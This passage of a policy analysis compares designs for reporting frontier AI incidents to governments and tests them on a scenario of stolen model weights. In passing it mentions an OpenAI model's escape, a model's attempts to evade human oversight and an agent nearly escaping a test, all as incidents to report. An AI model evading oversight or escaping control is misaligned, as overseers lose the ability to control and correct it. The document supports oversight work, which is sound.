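A developer might still comply, since the government is a customer and can put pressure on it in other ways. But if officials don't define what they are demanding, the company has to guess. Emil Michael's planned system is also meant to cover jailbreaks, which are not control incidents under the guidance of 16 October because a person is directing the model. Developers could therefore need one set of triggers for Michael's system and another for the three agencies, unless he adopts the agencies' triggers and adds to them.

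The task force's warning was also badly timed. Anthropic had found the incidents, told the agencies and briefed the White House, and within a day the task force publicly warned the whole industry about "delayed notification". Some criticism was fair, given how long the visa applications had gone unreported. But the accounts above mention no comparable White House statement about Google, whose case became public through a newspaper. A company comparing the two cases could decide that candour brings more trouble. The task force's later discussion of liability relief suggests that officials had noticed this problem.

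It will be hard to tell whether Washington's demand for reports worked. Between July and October, the Hugging Face incident made headlines, the EU gained the power to fine developers, Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI, and Washington began asking for reports. If developers notify governments faster in 2027, any of these could be the reason. The few dates so far show no clear improvement. Anthropic told the affected companies within three days in July, before Washington's demand, and took one to two weeks to tell the Philadelphia police in the autumn. The July incidents were more serious, so this comparison is rough.

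### The Paris Call

The Medicare case also crossed a border, and a US reporting system would not necessarily have warned Australia. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is one attempt to address this problem. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

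The promise in the Paris Call has no deadline, and without an agreed threshold each company can decide which incidents are serious. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about an incident it had already recorded, and the Paris Call would have allowed the same delay. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign. An alert sent under the Paris Call would therefore reach only some of the developers that need to search their own records, and the US government would have to learn of it another way.

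## Competing channel designs tested on one scenario

In 2026, reports of AI incidents arrived late, went to the wrong inbox or fell outside every reporting law. Most proposed fixes resemble one of four designs: an industry exchange, a government desk backed by a legal duty, a fusion center and an independent body. The designs differ mainly in who receives the first report and whether the developer has to send it.

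### The four designs

In an industry exchange, developers report to a body they run themselves, which passes some items to the government. The simplest version would add an official link to the Frontier Model Forum's agreement and would need no new law. The think tank CNAS (2025) made a similar recommendation, that AI companies join the planned AI-ISAC. Supporters argue that other developers' engineers will understand a report fastest and that companies are franker when no regulator is listening. Critics answer that the members would decide what officials hear, and that a company that withheld a report would lose little. An exchange also covers only its members.

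A government desk backed by a legal duty would take away that choice. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in June, is a detailed example. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the law covered. Covered developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable incident had happened, and sooner if there was an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. They could send an incomplete report and add to it later.

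Reportable events would include a credible attempt to steal weights, a model's attempts to evade human oversight, and dangerous capabilities in hacking or weapons. The bill would cover much of what California's law misses. It would also cover near-misses, but only where something other than the developer's safeguards, such as luck, prevented serious harm. This limit would keep the number of reports down, but it would also give companies a reason to credit their safeguards for preventing harm.

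Under the bill, nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer, and no government could use it to regulate the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. Plaintiffs could still sue using facts they obtained elsewhere. A violation could cost up to $2 million, with each further day counting as a new offence. The Commerce Department could also demand records, which would give it the audit power that Laube and Böhme's economic model requires. But the bill would not require the department to answer the developer or warn its competitors.

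*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran) argues that the United States has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong. The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would combine incident reporting with independent audits and an emergency power. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, its reporting deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and three of its four triggers require no actual harm. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said that an escape like OpenAI's "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Both bills went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

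Critics of a legal duty worry that it would produce late, irrelevant or trivial reports. A duty could also miss some incidents, depending on how it is written. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, would require reports about incidents after deployment, so it might not cover the theft of an unreleased model.

Cleared staff from companies and government would work together permanently in a fusion center, with their own secure computers. Hersman argues that developers can see suspicious behaviour inside their models while intelligence agencies know who is trying to obtain dangerous capabilities, and that no existing body can combine the two kinds of information. Companies would share suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts, capability findings and signs of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information.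 The center would pool anonymised data so rivals would not have to exchange it directly, which would reduce the antitrust risk.

Hersman models her proposed AI center on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings analysts from different agencies together under legal rules on information about Americans. Companies and agencies would govern the AI center jointly, and company staff could serve there on rotation. She would keep it out of foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement. It would start with biological risks because cyber threats already have other channels.

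One objection is that joint governance would give developers influence over a body that may need to challenge them. Another, based on Soghoian's complaint about the cryptographic weaknesses, is that people who learn the secret details can no longer correct bad public advice. Hersman would presumably reply to worries about secrecy that the information is already secret and companies now get very little of it.

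An independent body would take confidential reports, remove identifying details and publish the lessons, as NASA does for pilots. Supporters expect it to receive more reports than the other designs would because it can't punish anyone. Hoefer argues that a collection of near-miss reports could show which safeguards fail repeatedly and give insurers better evidence of which controls reduce risk. In 2024 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed a hybrid system that would use an independent outside organisation, possibly a government agency or a professional association.

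Independence can make a body fragile, however. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) prefers a federal reporting hub guaranteed by law, because existing incident databases depend on continued support from the organisations that run them. An independent body also has no power to seize a server, and it would struggle to hide who had reported because there are so few frontier developers.

### Better investigations and earlier warnings

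Other proposals would change what happens before or after a report, and could fit several of these designs. Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by GovAI in September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Kara would extend reporting duties to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation, and the law would specify which records developers must keep. He also wants more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to its operator, trials of safe harbors, and follow-up to check that a developer has fixed the problem and shared what it learned.

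Kara argues that the public learned about recent incidents from researchers, victims and companies' own announcements, although several places already had reporting laws. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) similarly criticizes US state laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation to conduct or what evidence to keep.

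Record-keeping seems the easiest of Kara's recommendations to defend, because investigators can't recover logs that were never kept. Independent investigations are more contentious because, although they would stop a developer from being the only judge of its own failure, they would give more people access to its secrets. NIST, NSA and CISA already advise developers to work with independent auditors, though following this advice is voluntary.

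In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) supports a reporting regime set by Congress. He argues that the recent failures came from badly built test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. On this view, Congress can act on failures that have already happened without deciding whether a company's claims about its model's power are true.

This is a good reason to treat testing failures as ordinary engineering problems. But if existing standards would have prevented them, Congress could require companies to follow those standards directly, and reporting would help check whether the standards worked. A regime based only on past failures would also miss capability discoveries.

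Earlier proposals for coordinated disclosure were designed for that case. In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed a clearinghouse that would receive evidence of dual-use capabilities from developers and other finders. It would pass the important reports to people who could prepare a defence. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* adds that developers would need protection from liability and that the government would need staff able to analyse their reports. It also suggests penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting, and approved auditors to help detect it.

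As with the cryptographic weaknesses, somebody would still have to decide how much to tell defenders.

### The scenario

Suppose that at 11 p.m. on a Friday, an alert at a US developer shows an employee's account sending files to a rented server abroad. The files are part of an unreleased model with strong hacking ability. Security staff cut the connection within minutes. The account also sent data on earlier nights, but staff can't tell how much because the logs have a gap. The employee may be stealing the weights, or someone else may have the employee's password.

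We assume that Congress has renewed the 2015 sharing law, that each design exists and has staff on duty, and that the government desk works under Moran's bill. The developer can call the FBI in every case. The table shows who else outside the company would probably know through each channel.

| Time since the alert | Industry exchange | Government desk | Fusion center | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
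| One hour | Perhaps the duty officer | Perhaps the duty officer | A few cleared staff | Nobody |
| One day | Exchange staff and CISA | Commerce, the FBI and intelligence agencies | Intelligence analysts and some cleared staff at rivals | Nobody |
| Three days | Rivals' security teams | Congressional leaders as well | Rivals' security teams, through an extract | A few staff, in confidence |
| Thirty days | Members know the method | Agencies have a fuller report | Cleared staff have most of the details | Staff are preparing a public lesson |

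### One hour

Perhaps six people at the company know about the theft. They have stopped the transfer, so the urgent problem is the server at the other end. The developer can email CISA the server's address and a short description of the theft, then call the FBI about it without losing the liability shield. The suspected employee's name may be relevant to the threat, but after one hour the company could easily accuse the wrong person.

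The FBI can ask the hosting company to preserve the server's contents and can start seeking a warrant. It can also advise on whether to lock the employee's account. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen 2026), a set of slides from the technology investor In-Q-Tel, lists nine topics for a company's response policy, including when to watch suspicious activity and when to stop it. Stopping this transfer was an easy decision because more of the weights could have been sent every minute. Locking the account is a harder decision because a thief would then know that the company had noticed.

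An industry exchange adds little at this point and requires another phone call. Telling rivals would also be risky because AI researchers often know people at other developers, and a friend could warn the employee. The fusion center could be the most useful channel if its analysts already know that a foreign service wants this model. But the developer's cleared liaison has to be reachable and able to get to a secure phone, and somebody still has to call the FBI because the center is separate from law enforcement.

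If the company had already reported the stolen model's hacking ability, as Moran's bill would require for a model that Commerce had designated, the government desk would know how dangerous the model was. Officials could then skip a long explanation in the middle of the night. The independent body has no useful role yet.

Rivals should learn nothing in the first hour. A false alarm would cause the developer some embarrassment, but it could do lasting harm to an innocent employee whose name leaked.

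### One day

By Saturday night, executives, lawyers and the hosting company know about the incident. The employee had no work reason to open the files and isn't answering the phone. The developer can send CISA more indicators from its logs, but it could lose the 2015 law's protection if it sends the full logs. It can give the FBI evidence of the suspected crime, but its lawyers may want a warrant or subpoena before it hands over private messages.

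Investigators can now seek a search warrant and ask police abroad about the server, and intelligence agencies can look for a buyer. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order a developer to take emergency action against a dangerous system. An order to shut down the model would not help here, because the developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

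Rivals now need a warning, because whoever recruited this employee may be approaching theirs. The industry exchange could warn them quickly if the developer agreed. The fusion center could tell cleared security chiefs at other companies without naming the victim, though they might guess who it was. The government desk would know about the theft, but under Moran's bill it could leave rivals uninformed.

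The company's main risk has changed from a false accusation to losing control of the response. The Commerce Department used an export restriction to take down Mythos and Fable 5 in June, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. A developer that reports stolen weights to Commerce might therefore worry that the department will block the launch of the original model. Blocking the launch would be understandable if officials thought it would help the thief work out how to use the copy, but it would also keep the model from defenders.

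### Three days

On Monday night, engineers conclude that the thief probably has all the weights. A company covered by the FRONTIER Act would be reaching its 72-hour deadline, if the period began with the alert. Under Moran's bill, the theft would probably count as an imminent risk, so the developer would already have sent an expedited report. Commerce would then have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders, including the chairs of both intelligence committees. This oversight is valuable, but many more people would know about the theft while the suspect may still be at large.

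The government can now warn hospitals, utilities and banks that attackers may soon have a better tool, but it has to decide how much to say. Advice to patch urgently is safe to give, but organisations hear it all the time. Describing the methods the model uses most often would help defenders more, but would be more dangerous if it leaked. The developer would want a confidentiality agreement before sending officials a general account of what the model can do, because the 2015 law may not protect that kind of information.

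Under the industry exchange, rivals could learn how the employee got past the access controls and check their own systems the same day. The fusion center could send them an extract, but only after someone approved its wording. The independent body might have received a confidential report by now, but if it published a warning this early, it would lose much of the confidentiality it had promised.

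The developer now risks a leak that frightens customers and investors before it can explain what happened. It also risks putting an error in a written report. A company that reported a partial copy on Saturday and a complete one on Monday has done nothing improper, but a plaintiff could present the change as concealment. Moran's bill would keep both reports out of court and allow corrections.

### Thirty days

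After a month, the FBI has arrested the employee and the company is almost certain that the copy was complete, but nobody has found the copy. Because the arrest is public, the independent body can hardly disguise the case when it publishes its lesson. It could still explain how a gap in the logs hid the earlier transfers, which would help smaller developers outside the exchange.

The industry exchange has probably given its members the best technical account. Nobody there has the authority to ask why the company ignored several nights of unusual traffic, and other members may avoid the question because they have similar problems. The government desk can ask that question and demand the records. Kara's proposed investigators could do the same, and they would be more independent of both the company and the department.

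Cleared staff at the fusion center may know the most about who wanted the model. They can also keep looking for signs that it is being used in attacks, which no other design does as well. But the public would have little way to judge whether the government acted sensibly unless Congress or an inspector general examined the case.

The developer could now face suits from investors or from victims of attacks that used the stolen model, and protection for the report would not prevent those suits.

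If the company had kept quiet throughout, the industry exchange and the independent body would probably never learn of the theft unless an employee talked or the model surfaced. The fusion center might learn of it from foreign intelligence. Under the legal duty, the company would face accumulated penalties, but only if someone eventually discovered the theft. All four designs therefore need a second source of evidence, such as the hosting company that saw the transfer.

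### What exercises have shown

CISA tried out some of these decisions in 2024. Its first AI tabletop exercise, on 13 June, brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

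CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It gives companies checklists of what to include when they voluntarily report an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and explains how CISA will handle the information. The checklists are a useful starting point for the theft scenario, because tired, frightened staff shouldn't have to decide what to put in a first report. But the playbook doesn't require companies to report, and it was written for cybersecurity incidents rather than capability discoveries.

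The public lessons from these exercises are fairly general. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* concluded that participants needed robust ways to exchange information quickly and securely. In *Thoughts*, the blogger josephtlucas praised CISA's work but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve at once, and that it would be better to ask what each party lacks and would gain from sharing. The theft scenario supports this, since the FBI needs the server's address, rivals need the method, and a hospital needs advice on what to patch.

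Later exercises concentrated on political leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a crisis involving robots. Their priorities included faster technical analysis and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The sessions were part of a larger RAND series, which according to Girven had run 52 times with nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours.

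*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In each session, 15 to 20 officials had to respond to criminals using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Exercises like these can reveal disagreements about who is in charge, but they begin with the right people already in the room, which took nine days to arrange in the Medicare case.

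Companies also rehearse privately. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, mainly by educating members of Congress, who might then legislate quickly. OpenAI said it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. Preparing for the political reaction is reasonable, but security engineers would still need to know whom to call about an incident outside office hours.

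An exercise can test contacts, equipment and roles, but not how candid a company will be under legal threat, because nobody can sue over a fictional failure and participants have no reason to hide it. Organisers could make the test somewhat more realistic by calling without warning at night and giving the company's real lawyers a draft report about an embarrassing invented mistake. They could then measure how long the lawyers took and what they removed. Companies would probably still seem more candid than they would be in a real case.

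### How the designs compare

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the scenario and the earlier evidence from cybersecurity. They assume competent staff, which is optimistic for any of the designs.

| | Industry exchange | Government desk with a legal duty | Fusion center | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast between members, slower to government | Fast if it accepts brief first notices at any hour | Fast for cleared staff, slower for others | Slow |
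| Candour | Good on attackers' methods, weaker on a company's own failures | Limited by fear of enforcement | Good if companies trust the limits on use | Best for near-misses |
| Coverage | Members only | All developers the law designates | Developers with cleared staff | Anyone willing to report |
| Protection of secrets | Weak against rivals | Depends on many agencies and on Congress | Strong | Good for details, poor for the reporter's identity |
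| Resistance to free riding | Weak | Strong if somebody audits | Moderate, because it can reserve some intelligence for contributors | Weak |
| Accountability | Weak | Strong | Weak without outside oversight | Moderate, through public lessons |

The ratings would change with the type of report. An independent body looks much better for an agent that nearly escaped a test, because there is time to investigate and nobody needs a warrant. A fusion center looks better for a finding about pathogens, because defenders may need secret intelligence and publishing the lessons could be dangerous. For stolen weights, the government desk is strongest if it can answer at night, but rivals still need another route for technical details.

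These designs can also coexist. Hersman presents the fusion center as a supplement to ISACs and existing testing arrangements, and the House bills would not stop developers from sharing with one another. The difficulty is deciding what happens when information given to one body is also relevant to another.

### Should urgent warnings and regulatory reports go separately?

An urgent warning is a few lines that may turn out to be wrong, while a regulatory report is a fuller account that officials can use to judge whether a company followed the rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers how agencies with and without regulatory powers differ and what mandatory and voluntary reporting can each contribute. For AI, the question is whether the office that receives the first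 warning should be separate from the one that can punish the company that sent it.

The main argument for separating the channel from regulators is that companies would report more candidly and quickly. In the scenario, an engineer could email the server's address within the hour if the company knew that no regulator would examine the wording. A regulator rarely needs that email the same night. Britain's NCSC and NASA's reporting system for pilots already work on this principle.

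Separate routes also create problems. A security team has to remember what to send to each office, and any difference between the two accounts may look like dishonesty. Officials who took the urgent call might learn that the company had ignored basic security but have to keep quiet about it. A developer could also send embarrassing facts through the protected route first and later argue that the regulator couldn't use them. If the public discovered that one part of government had known for months while another knew nothing, trust in both would suffer.

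Under Moran's bill, the developer would instead send its reports to one department, which could share them with other agencies, and the limits on their use would apply to every recipient. This is simpler than two routes and lets intelligence agencies and the FBI work from the same facts. But it depends on the developer trusting all those agencies to obey the limits, and a regulator that has read a report will know where to look for independent evidence.

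A compromise would be a single contact point with two separate files. The developer would send the response team a short first notice, which would count towards its legal deadline, and the team would tell the regulator only that a notice had arrived and when. The developer would owe the regulator a full report later, perhaps after 30 days, and could not leave out a fact on the grounds that it had already appeared in the first notice. The response team could share the first notice's contents with the regulator to prevent serious harm.

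In the theft scenario, this would let the developer ask for help on Friday night and explain its missing logs a month later. Congress would have to write the separation into law and stop the regulator from demanding the first notice as soon as it learned the notice existed.
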